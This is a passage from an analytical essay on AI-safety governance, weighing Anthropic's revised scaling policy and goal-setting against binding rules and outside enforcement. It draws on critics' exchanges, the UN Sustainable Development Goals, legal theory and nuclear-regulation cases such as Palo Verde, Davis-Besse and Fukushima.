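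The record on security was more mixed. The same safety level required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, and the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make very large files harder to steal. Karnofsky thought these limits were a reasonable bet but worried that they had drawn effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small repairs that protect against all sorts of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others read it as a less demanding standard that the company could probably have met without the new limits.

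The next levels up caused a different problem. Staff generally took them to require protection against government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to much the same effect. He thought it would be a mistake for one company to do that alone, which is a separate argument about competition rather than goals. The urgency that had driven the work on jailbreaks disappeared. As he saw it, the teams could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

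Karnofsky concluded from this that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. The original rules were based on what protections would make a given risk low, without regard to whether anyone could build them. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner will go faster trying to beat a personal record than trying to beat the world record.

He added that a goal should be "robustly beneficial", meaning it should still look worthwhile if circumstances change. A rule constrains later decisions, which helps if the rule turns out to be right but makes it harder to do the right thing if it was based on a bad guess. Such a rule can also lead to Goodharting, in which people who think it unreasonable comply with its wording without serving its purpose. When Anthropic drafted its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Karnofsky and colleagues asked the people who would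 do the work whether each goal was feasible. They also tried to imagine situations in which they would regret committing to it.

### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky's other main complaint was that the old rules put pressure on risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a halt or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself.

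The operator with the warning light, which stood to save 80 by carrying on, shows why this happens. Without a binding rule, the operator can admit that the warning has appeared and still carry on, so it loses nothing by being honest. With an effective rule, admitting the warning means stopping, and the operator keeps the 80 by deciding that it was a false reading. A penalty that fully deters open breaches thus gives the operator a reason to deceive itself about whether the condition has been met.

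Ambiguous evidence makes self-deception easier. Anthropic switched on its third-level safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. To address this, under the third version of the policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which are meant to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, without triggering a halt.

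One can accept this explanation of the problem but prefer outside review as the remedy. The pressure arises because the company that assesses the risk also bears the consequences of the finding, so an outside assessor could relieve it while leaving those consequences in place. Karnofsky was excited about external review, but he thought Anthropic would have little recourse against a reviewer who judged it unreasonably, and he had trouble identifying reviewers who were both qualified and free of ties to the company. The new policy required such review only at a very high level of capability, although Anthropic was aiming to start much sooner.

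The jailbreak example is also weaker evidence for goals than it seems, because the safeguards were a success of the old policy, under which Anthropic was supposed to have them in place before it released a sufficiently dangerous model. Karnofsky answered that most of the force came from everyone knowing that the leadership backed the goal, and that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews could still supply a good deal of it. He admitted that it was "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap would be as powerful.

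It is also hard to know in advance what is achievable. Karnofsky says only that the jailbreak target turned out to be achievable. A company that in 2023 set only targets its engineers were sure they could meet might never have set that one. People who choose their own targets are also often tempted to choose easy ones. Even a goal that a company can reach may fall far short of what would make its technology safe. Karnofsky accepts this, and Anthropic's policy now lists separately what the whole industry would have to do.

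### Freedom to do nothing

A company that is free to change its safety plans for good reasons can also change them for bad ones, or publish empty plans. Karnofsky raised this objection himself. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but little in it requires them to be good. A less careful company could copy the policy and fill its documents with platitudes.

He replied that outsiders can compare the documents themselves. If Anthropic publishes a detailed report and a rival publishes a thin one, critics will notice, and the rival will feel pressure to catch up. He had come to think that companies compete to match one another's visible good practice more than the wording of one another's policies. He acknowledged that the strength of this pressure depends on how much people worry about AI. He expected companies that don't care about safety at all to drop a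 strict commitment as soon as it hurt, so he thought little was lost by not asking them for one. The documents also have some effect inside a company. After Anthropic published a report on its third-level safeguards, staff who proposed weakening a safeguard would hear that they would have to explain the change in the next edition.

The reply is plausible where there are few companies, the documents are detailed and knowledgeable people read them. It is weaker against the empty target in the ambition example, since a company that earns credit for announcing a goal has no reason to welcome comparison afterwards. It also relies on Anthropic's documents staying good, which depends on who runs the company.

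### What the Sustainable Development Goals changed

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are an unusually well-studied case of governing by goals without penalties, though they do not deal directly with catastrophic risk. The General Assembly adopted the 17 goals in 2015, with 169 targets on matters such as poverty, health and the environment, most of them due by 2030. The goals are not legally binding. Countries report on their own progress in voluntary reviews at a regular UN forum, where others can comment and compare.

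Progress has been poor. The United Nations (2026) had trend data for 139 of the targets and found 36 percent on track or making moderate progress, 49 percent advancing too slowly and 15 percent below their 2015 level. These figures can't show what the goals achieved, because nobody knows how the same countries would have done without them.

The political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a 2022 review, for which 61 scholars assessed more than 3,000 studies. They looked for changes in how governments talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions such as ministries and committees, and found mostly changes in talk. Governments cited the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews, but the reviewers found little sign that the goals had led governments to pass more demanding laws or redirect money. Governments tended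 to pick the goals that matched what they already meant to do. In some of the studies, researchers warned that companies were using the language of the goals to make business as usual look better.

A weakness in the review's method probably strengthens this conclusion. Many of the underlying studies assumed that the goals caused any change in line with them after 2015, which would tend to exaggerate the goals' influence, yet the reviewers still found little. However, they worked mostly from English-language journal articles and could not take account of the latest events. More recently, Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, described the programme as being in serious crisis, but also found that governments at several levels had tried to build the goals into their institutions and policies, with results that varied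 widely from place to place.

Goal-setting theory would have predicted much of the trouble. Many governments lack the money to reach the targets, and their commitment is often weak. Some of the goals also conflict, since economic growth can make the environmental targets harder to meet. With 169 targets, a government can nearly always point to one it is meeting. A company's short list of dated goals, with staff responsible for each, avoids some of these problems. But the forum where countries present their voluntary reviews resembles the comparison of documents that Karnofsky relies on. The 2022 review found that the forum had helped countries learn from one another, but found no robust evidence that it had pushed them to make deeper changes.

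The goals did more where people already wanted to act on them. Cities were often ahead of their national governments, and campaigners in several countries used the goals to hold officials to their promises. Karnofsky similarly concedes that he expects an AI company's safety policy to have most of its effect through employees who take it seriously.

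## The case for combining the two, and the case that only outside enforcement counts

Goals have had the most effect where people already wanted to reach them, and penalties matter most for people who don't. Some writers conclude from this that a regulator needs both. Others think neither protects the public unless someone outside the organisation can enforce it.

### When a rule is worth its cost

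*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two kinds of legal command. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, is set before anyone acts. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is set afterwards, when a court decides what was reasonable. Both are binding, unlike an aspirational goal, because a court can fine a driver for violating either.

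Under a rule, the lawmaker works out what safe driving is once and in advance, which is expensive. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what a court would accept, and every court has to work it out again. Suppose a rule costs W more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper overall once people have applied it more than W/s times. If W is 1,000 and s is 5, the threshold is 200 applications. A speed limit passes that on its first morning, but a law on a kind of dispute that arises once a decade may never be applied that many times.

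Another advantage of rules, in Kaplow's analysis, is that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. A standard also gives an operator room to argue, because the operator knows far better than any court what a safeguard would have cost.

The case for rules is strong where a rare disaster grows out of daily conduct. A legislature could instead set a standard, making operators liable for carelessness and letting a court define carelessness after an accident. That would spare it from writing rules when most plants will never have a disaster. But the value of a rule depends on how often people engage in the conduct it governs, however rare the harm may be. A crew that reads a pressure gauge every hour takes 8,760 readings a year, and a rule about what to do at a given reading applies every time. The court's ruling would also come too late, since an operator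 that owns 2,000 cannot pay for a loss of 50,000.

A rule is worth the effort of writing if it will be applied often, but frequent use gives little help in deciding what the rule should say. Thousands of gauge readings will show whether crews obey the limit, but almost nothing about whether the limit prevents a meltdown. Engineers can use physics and destructive testing to work out a safe limit for a steel vessel. People who write rules for a new technology often can't do the equivalent, so their rules will forbid some harmless things and allow some dangerous ones.

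Both kinds of conduct occur at AI companies. Staff often ask for access to model weights, and security engineers know a good deal about controlling access, so exact rules make sense there. A developer decides whether a major new model is safe to release perhaps a few times a year, on evidence that differs each time. That decision seems better suited to a standard, with someone qualified judging it before the release rather than after harm occurs.

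Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can set one speed limit for every road, or different limits for lorries, rain and school hours. Critics often object that triggers are too crude, but sometimes the solution is a more detailed rule rather than a vaguer one.

### A floor with goals above it

The simplest way to combine the tools is to set a minimum with binding rules and use goals for anything beyond it. In the earlier example, a penalty of 40 for a missed promise led an operator to promise a 30 percent cut in risk when it had an even chance of reaching 60. Now suppose the law requires 30 and punishes any shortfall heavily, while the operator announces 60 as a goal and loses nothing if it fails. The penalty no longer discourages the operator from announcing 60, because it doesn't apply to the goal. If the operator really tries, the risk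 falls by 45 percent on average. If the announcement was empty, the public still gets a 30 percent cut. The law also secures that cut from a careless operator that would otherwise have done nothing.

The main danger is that companies treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. The minimum is itself an exact target, and people tend to stop at targets, as the New York taxi drivers did on rainy days. An engineer who proposes something better then has to explain why the company should do more than the law requires. The minimum can become the working definition of safe, even if its drafters meant only to exclude the worst practice.

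Lawmakers can unintentionally discourage companies from trying new safety measures. Karnofsky argued in defending Anthropic's 2026 revision that it is much easier for regulators to require what companies already do. If so, a company that exceeds the legal minimum this year may find that next year's minimum has risen to match what it does. Economists call this a ratchet. It is good for safety as long as companies keep exceeding the minimum, but a company that expects every costly experiment to become a permanent duty has a reason not to experiment. A company far ahead of its rivals may have less reason to hold back, since a higher minimum would cost them more.

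### Principles first, rules later

Governments can also use the tools in sequence. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed this for the most advanced AI systems in *From Principles to Rules*. Governments would first legally require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. As regulators learned which practices worked, they would replace more of the principles with specific rules. Even the broad principles would be legally binding, unlike a company's published goals.

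The proposal depends on close supervision from the start. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and they want regulators to have the power to correct practices that violate the principles. Independent groups would test models and check that developers had followed their own policies. Some requirements could be exact immediately, such as the categories of information that developers must report. A standards body could set the level of jailbreak resistance that models must reach and let developers choose the method.

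The reasoning is that nobody yet knows enough to write the detailed rules, and that the people who know most work for the companies. Regulators would find it much easier to judge a safeguard that a developer proposes than to design one. A principle also leaves developers free to invent better safeguards, which they have little reason to do under a rule that prescribes a method.

Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. They assume, for instance, that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is plausible for a handful of companies worth billions. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but admit it is unclear which approach this favours. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also find ways round a rule.

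American nuclear regulators began with concrete rules written by their own experts and moved towards principles later. The US government's guidance for biological laboratories assigns containment measures to each of its Biosafety Levels, including where to put handwashing sinks. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its own policy on the Biosafety Levels, at a time when the science of testing AI models was much less mature than laboratory practice. That difference in maturity may explain some of the trouble that Karnofsky later described with the policy's higher levels.

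Any plan to start with principles and add exact rules later risks never reaching the rules. Companies have reason to like the stage in which they interpret the principles, and regulators need money and staff to move beyond it. Each new generation of models also lets opponents of rules argue, plausibly, that practice has not settled yet.

Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that voluntary commitments would lead to a law, but it did not follow. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zvi, blamed a change in political will, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of setting sensible exact thresholds years in advance. Thomas counted discovering that difficulty as a partial success, because a voluntary trial exposes a bad design before legislators lock it in. That is a reasonable defence of voluntary trials, though the lesson has value only if somebody uses it to write a better law.

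Zvi drew a more worrying conclusion from Karnofsky's premise that lawmakers find it easiest to require what companies have already committed to. If a company withdraws its commitments, lawmakers have less that they can easily require. A legislature could reduce this danger by giving the regulator a deadline for its first exact rules, but the deadline would work only if the regulator faced consequences for missing it.

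### Binding firms to plan

Legislators can also require an organisation to plan without telling it what the plan must contain. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this management-based regulation in a 2003 article of that title, which included food safety as a case. American meat plants, for example, must identify the steps at which contamination could occur, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decide in advance what to do with a batch that misses it. Each plant in effect writes its own if-then rules, which the law makes binding.

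Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries where firms differ too much for a single rule and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Catastrophic risk meets the second condition almost by definition. The recent California and New York laws on AI safety frameworks take roughly this approach.

It has the same problem as the ambition example, however. A company that writes its own plan and is penalised for breaking it has a reason to promise little. A regulator can counter this only if it has the authority to reject a weak plan and enough knowledge to recognise one. Coglianese and Lazer pointed out that it is often unclear what good management is, which makes weak plans harder to recognise and reject. Without serious review, a firm can meet its duty by writing a plan that doesn't change how it operates.

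### A promise its maker can rewrite

Layers, sequences and planning duties all rely at some point on an outsider with power over the company. On a more sceptical view, nearly all of their effect comes from that outsider's power, and a promise the company can rewrite is not a commitment, however precisely it is worded.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued for this view when Anthropic revised its policy in 2026. He is the critic who says he heard the mast comparison from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times. In the exchanges that Zvi collected, an Anthropic researcher described the revision as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka answered that a company cannot do this by making firm commitments, because trying one after another shows that none was firm. When another employee wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting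 on its internal models, Habryka said "intending" would be more accurate. He reasoned that Anthropic had just disowned most of what people ordinarily mean by a commitment, so no outsider could later complain that it had broken one.

Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the old rule, which he believed had always been unworkable for a company with its aims. He also thought people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. He mostly objected to what the company gained before it dropped the rule. By his account, employees who described the policy as binding won social approval for working there, and critics left them alone.

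Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, also argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the company's commitments to promote voluntary if-then rules at a time when governments were more open to binding regulation. If he is right, self-imposed rules did some harm by taking the place of the only kind that could bind companies. Thomas replied that the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Both could be true, since a company's intentions don't determine how lawmakers respond. Judging the commitments' effect would require knowing what legislators would have done if no company had offered any.

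Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, argued from AI companies' past behavior instead. He wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever given Anthropic's policy any credence. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to do something expensive for safety later had always reneged when the time came. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who he said turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold to Google because it promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky wrote that Hassabis kept his side of the deal but Google did not.

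Yudkowsky's tally comes from memory and covers few companies, but he was right to limit it to promises that were hard to keep. An organisation that keeps a hundred easy promises has shown little about what it will do when stopping would hurt it five times as much as carrying on. He also asked people to count only final outcomes and not to credit a promise before it became hard to keep. This is a sensible way to judge any self-imposed commitment, including the goals with target dates that replaced Anthropic's earlier commitments.

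### What embarrassment can do

The usual reply is that outsiders without legal power can still make a company worse off for breaking a promise. Karnofsky relied on embarrassment, employees who take a policy seriously and public comparison between companies. In the operator's case, these add up to c, the loss from cancelling one's own penalty, and the sceptics still have to show that c is always too small to deter cancellation.

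Zvi gave the most direct account of how this penalty arises. He argued that people's anger at Anthropic was the mechanism that was supposed to enforce the policy, so Karnofsky was wrong to treat it as a further reason for having no commitments. Zvi also thought that the old, softly binding promises had been very good for safety while Anthropic treated breaking them as damaging to itself. Habryka's call for accountability likewise makes sense only if blame has some effect. The two critics doubt that blame is enough on its own, but they don't claim that it has no effect.

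The revision gives a rough idea of how strong the mechanism was. The Wall Street Journal and *Time* both reported that Anthropic was retreating from its safety pledges, and the company went ahead anyway. But according to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of such a change by January 2025, more than a year before it took effect. Friction inside the company seems to have acted a little like the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended. It would have helped somewhat against a sudden temptation, but it was not enough to stop leaders who firmly believed the old rule was wrong.

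One of Zvi's readers pointed out another weakness of anger as a penalty. The community was punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than it punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had hardly taken safety seriously. A penalty that falls only on companies that make promises discourages companies from making them. A law avoids this problem because it also applies to companies that promise nothing.

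Public comparison is supposed to solve part of the problem by directing attention to what companies do. Thomas argued that people treated the text of the old policy as fixed and gave too little thought to whether its requirements were any good, while the new documents give critics more substance to work with. He predicted that few people would engage with that substance and that most of the discussion would concern the broken pledge. Zvi agreed that the pledge would dominate discussion, but replied that statements of intent are much harder to criticise productively than commitments. If both are right, comparison needs informed readers who continue the work after the news has passed.

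Companies also sometimes accept harm to their own interests to defend a principle that no earlier rule obliged them to defend. Zvi credited Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War, and concluded that a stand a company takes now is a better reason for hope than a promise to take one later. This counts against the idea that companies respond only to enforcement. But it does little to support self-imposed rules, because Anthropic acted on its judgement at the time and not on a commitment made in advance.

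### Evidence that would separate the positions

Zvi has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at serious cost to itself. Such a pause would be strong evidence that he was wrong only if the company could have rewritten the rule and no regulator or major customer was forcing it to pause. A company might also pause because its model was not ready and then credit its principles.

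The absence of a pause is harder to interpret. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the claim, and by April 2026 the price was close to zero. But Anthropic revised its policy without first acknowledging that a pause was required, so nobody saw what it would have done under the old rule. Sceptics will reply that rewriting the rule before it forced a pause is the failure they predicted. They have a point, although a company might also revise a rule early because the rule is bad.

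Outsiders can test the combinations more easily. If firms treat the legal minimum as all they need to do, their safety results should bunch just above it and stay there after they announce goals. If goals improve safety beyond what the law requires, results should spread upwards, and more so for firms with exact targets than for firms with vague ones. Where principles are meant to become binding rules over time, people can count how many the regulator has converted after five years, and check whether it has ever rejected a company's safety case or plan. If a regulator has accepted every plan, the firms it supervises may be excellent, but more probably it lacks the staff or the power to refuse.

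Embarrassment should work best on what outsiders can see. If companies keep their promises mainly to avoid it, they will meet their published goals and neglect equally important unpublished work. Only people with inside access could confirm this pattern. Comparing companies that make promises with companies that don't is less informative, because companies that are already careful are more likely to make promises.

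The cleanest test would follow a promise that began as company policy and later became law with the same wording, and compare what companies did before and after the change when the promise became expensive to keep. But legislators tend to act when the public is worried, and public worry also makes embarrassment more damaging to companies. The comparison would therefore need to include similar companies that the law did not cover.

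## Do binding rules hold when they become costly? Evidence from nuclear power

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses about $960,000 in sales for every day the reactor is shut down, and still has to pay staff and lenders. Few other industries put binding rules under so much financial pressure, and nuclear regulators keep extensive records.

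Supporters of if-then rules predict that an exact trigger and an outside enforcer will stop a plant even when a shutdown is that expensive. Time inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the enforcer will insist on a shutdown. Supporters of goals expect trouble earlier, while people are deciding whether the plant has reached the trigger. Those who trust only outside enforcement predict that operators will neglect voluntary measures against rare accidents.

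### A repair with a deadline

Shutting down at a safety limit is a last resort. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires automatic protective devices, set to correct a fault before pressure or temperature reaches the limit. These devices act without a manager's decision, so cost has little chance to influence the outcome.

People handle slower problems by following the "limiting conditions for operation" in each licence, which set out the minimum equipment that must be working for the plant to run safely. If any of this equipment fails, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the licence permits.

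Emergency diesel generators are a good example. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the cooling pumps always need electricity. They normally draw it from the grid, and the generators take over if the grid fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard specifications for each make of reactor. Those for Westinghouse plants require two grid connections and two working generators.

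Suppose one generator breaks down at noon on a Monday. The crew must check the grid connections by one o'clock and every eight hours after that. It normally has 24 hours to establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or to start that generator to prove it works. The broken generator must be back in service by noon on Thursday. If it isn't, the crew must take the reactor out of operation by six that evening and bring it to a cooler shutdown state by midnight. If both generators fail, the crew has two hours to repair one.

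The NRC explained the 72-hour limit in *AC Sources* (2001), its commentary on the same rule for another make of reactor. The limit takes account of the remaining power sources, a reasonable time for repairs and the low chance of an accident in the meantime. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year with both generators and 1 in 10,000 with one, three days with one generator add about 0.7 in a million to the risk. Two months would add about 15 in a million.

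The 2001 text also closed a loophole. If a second power source failed just before the crew repaired the first, and another failure followed in the same way, a plant could run for nine days without its full set. The NRC added an overall limit of six days. The current Westinghouse text has no such limit for these repairs, and it lets plants calculate a longer repair time under an approved risk programme.

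### A repair that took too long

On 15 December 2016 a diesel generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona failed during a routine test. NRC staff recorded that the engine threw out large quantities of oil and metal debris. Palo Verde's specifications allowed ten days for a repair, and this repair would take much longer, so the plant faced a shutdown.

The operator asked for an emergency licence change, and on 23 December, eight days after the failure, the NRC extended the limit to 21 days. A week later the operator asked for more time, and the NRC granted a one-time extension to 62 days, according to the Federal Register. Unit 3 produces about 1,300 megawatts, so at $30 per megawatt-hour the 52 extra days were worth up to $49 million in sales.

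Troy Pruett, the NRC official who supervised the agency's resident inspectors in that region, filed two formal dissents arguing that the agency should not have approved either extension. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the NRC published his dissents, a review panel's report and a senior official's decision in July 2017, long after the 62 days had passed. Lingam, the NRC's project manager for the plant, describes a later amendment that let Palo Verde manage some of its repair times through a risk programme, so part of what had needed an emergency request became routine.

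The extensions may have been sound engineering, since the other power sources still worked and the NRC could estimate the risk of waiting. But the agency had set the ten-day limit in advance and changed it as soon as it would have shut down the plant. Still, the owner had to ask the NRC, an outside body, for the change, whereas a company can amend its own handbook. The NRC also had to publish its decision, and an official who disagreed could put his reasons on record.

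### The goals above the rules

Rules about generators and pumps don't settle how safe a whole plant should be. The NRC began to address that question after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. In 1980, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a trial scheme with two numbers for each kind of risk: an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level as a goal. When the NRC issued its final Safety Goal Policy Statement in 1986, it kept only the goals. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the agency published in 2025, describes what happened to the numbers afterward.

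The policy aims for nuclear plants to add no significant risk to their neighbours' lives. The NRC measured this against the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of their cancer risk from all other causes.

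About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, and 0.1 percent of that is 5 in 10 million. Cancer kills about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the same percentage gives a goal of 2 in a million. No plant's accident record is long enough to show whether the plant meets either goal.

Regulators therefore worked back to something engineers can estimate from the reliability of pumps, valves and power supplies. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Its advisers paired this with a second figure, under which the containment building would fail in no more than one such accident in ten. Together these allow one large release per 100,000 years. The goal for prompt deaths then holds as long as an average close neighbour's chance of dying in a large release is below 5 percent:

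(1 in 10,000) × (1 in 10) × 5% = 5 in 10 million.

The cancer goal holds if an average neighbour's chance of a fatal cancer is below 2 percent after any core damage, whether or not the containment fails. The benchmark is less strict than it sounds when applied to a whole country. If 95 reactors each only just met it, together they would have about one core-damage accident a century.

Another numerical target worked less well. The 1986 policy suggested keeping large releases below one per million reactor-years. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large" and found that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. In 1993 the Commission let them stop work on the definition.

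Plants are not required to meet any of these numbers. In 1989 the advisory committee understood the staff to be proposing "a sort of aspirational objective which would be sought but not necessarily reached". The Commission directed its staff to use the goals to judge the regulations as a whole, but not to make the core-damage benchmark a requirement. According to an NRC policy paper, the statement was not a regulation but influenced many regulatory actions.

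The goals got much of that influence from a binding procedure. When the NRC wants to require an improvement beyond what it considers adequate protection, it must show that the change would make an existing plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. Staff screen such proposals against the safety goals. A plant that already does much better than the benchmark often avoids new requirements, so the goal can limit safety spending as well as encourage it. The advisers had warned in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate these decisions. If a company publishes a numerical safety goal, people may likewise use it to justify ending safety improvements.

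### From a risk number to a fixed response

In 2000 the NRC tied enforcement more directly to risk estimates through the Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors report faults in how an operator runs its plant, and analysts estimate how much each one raised the yearly chance of core damage. The agency assigns each fault a colour based on this estimate, and the colour largely determines what the agency does next.

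| Colour | Rise in the yearly chance of core damage | NRC response to one such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Normal inspections continue, and the operator corrects the fault |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check that the operator has found the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors examine the causes and how far the problem extends |
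| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A large team examines the whole plant, and senior officials consider further orders |

Further bad findings move a plant up the scale, and at the top the NRC does not allow it to operate. Regional managers don't have to decide case by case how hard to press each company, and they need approval from the agency's senior staff to depart from the scheme. Most findings are rated green, the lowest level. In 2016, for example, NRC's *Component Design Bases Inspection* at Palo Verde reported four green findings, all violations of NRC requirements, and the NRC issued no formal citation for any of them.

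Some colours are also based on simple counts. Under the original scheme, an operator that had more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation would move out of green. Such counts are hard to dispute, but they give a crew a small reason to put off a shutdown it isn't sure it needs. The colours for faults have a more serious weakness, because analysts can only rate faults that inspectors have noticed.

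### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC learned of cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel at a plant in South Carolina. Cracked tubes could leak the reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, or break off. That August the agency asked operators of similar plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A proper inspection required shutting down the reactor. CBS News later reported that 14 plants were due for inspection that autumn. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel anyway.

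Davis-Besse's licence already prohibited any leak through the pressure boundary, the metal barrier that holds the reactor's cooling water, and required a prompt shutdown if there was one. But nobody could tell from the control room whether the tubes were leaking, and FirstEnergy argued that they were sound. So the rule alone could not trigger a shutdown, and NRC officials had to decide whether they were worried enough to order one.

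The NRC came close to ordering Davis-Besse to shut down. An internal memorandum, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (2001), is dated 21 November, and the agency also drafted an announcement that the plant must close by 31 December. After further discussion, it accepted a compromise under which FirstEnergy would shut the plant down in mid-February. NRC inspectors recorded the shutdown on 16 February 2002, 47 days after the original deadline.

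On 7 March workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel, probably over several years, and left only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

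GAO found that there had been warning signs for years. Resident inspectors knew of acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with the same material, but they didn't recognise what these meant or fully report them to colleagues who might have. The NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy a good performer while the steel was probably corroding, and good performers received fewer inspections.

The NRC's decision to wait was also poorly founded. The agency had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so it used its guidance for licence change requests, and didn't always follow it. Staff initially found that the plant failed several of the safety tests in that guidance, and GAO could not establish whether or how the plant later passed them. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally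 accepted. The NRC gave no written rationale for its decision for more than a year.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, had concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, and that the agency had in effect demanded proof of a safety problem before it would act. The chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), accepting one of the Inspector General's five findings in part and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC released his letter with a point-by-point rebuttal in its *Notice to Editors* (2003).

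The commissioners could reasonably argue that staff in November were considering cracked tubes and that nobody at the agency knew about the hole in the lid. But the estimated risk from the cracks alone was already above the accepted level, so the agency didn't need to know about the hole to order a shutdown. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for such decisions, and the agency refused. NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft lacked balance.

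In a 2006 settlement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy paid $28 million and accepted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay. This fits Karnofsky's account of pressure on risk assessments. Having an outside regulator didn't protect against that pressure here, because the NRC relied on what the company told it about a place that its own inspectors couldn't see.

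The NRC was much firmer once the reactor had stopped. It put Davis-Besse under special oversight, rated the corrosion finding red, its most serious category, and kept the plant closed until March 2004. By pressing for a 47-day delay, FirstEnergy may have saved the expense of a separate shutdown, but it then lost two years of electricity sales and paid for extensive repairs. The NRC had needed to justify any order to shut the plant down, but once the plant was closed, FirstEnergy had to satisfy the NRC before restarting it.

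### Fukushima

Japan's regulators had no comparable order to draft, because they had left preparation for severe accidents largely to the operators. From 1992 they encouraged companies to prepare voluntarily for accidents worse than a plant's design allowed for, such as a long loss of all electrical power. This was close to a system of goals without penalties.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all but one of them. Three reactors melted down. American rules allow three days to repair one generator because the other power sources are unlikely to fail in the meantime, but at Fukushima the tsunami disabled nearly all the generators at once.

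An independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident "profoundly manmade" in its July 2012 report. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had not prepared for one, and the regulators had not ordered it to. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, above the main site's height of about 10 metres, but the company gave that figure to the regulator only four days before the accident.

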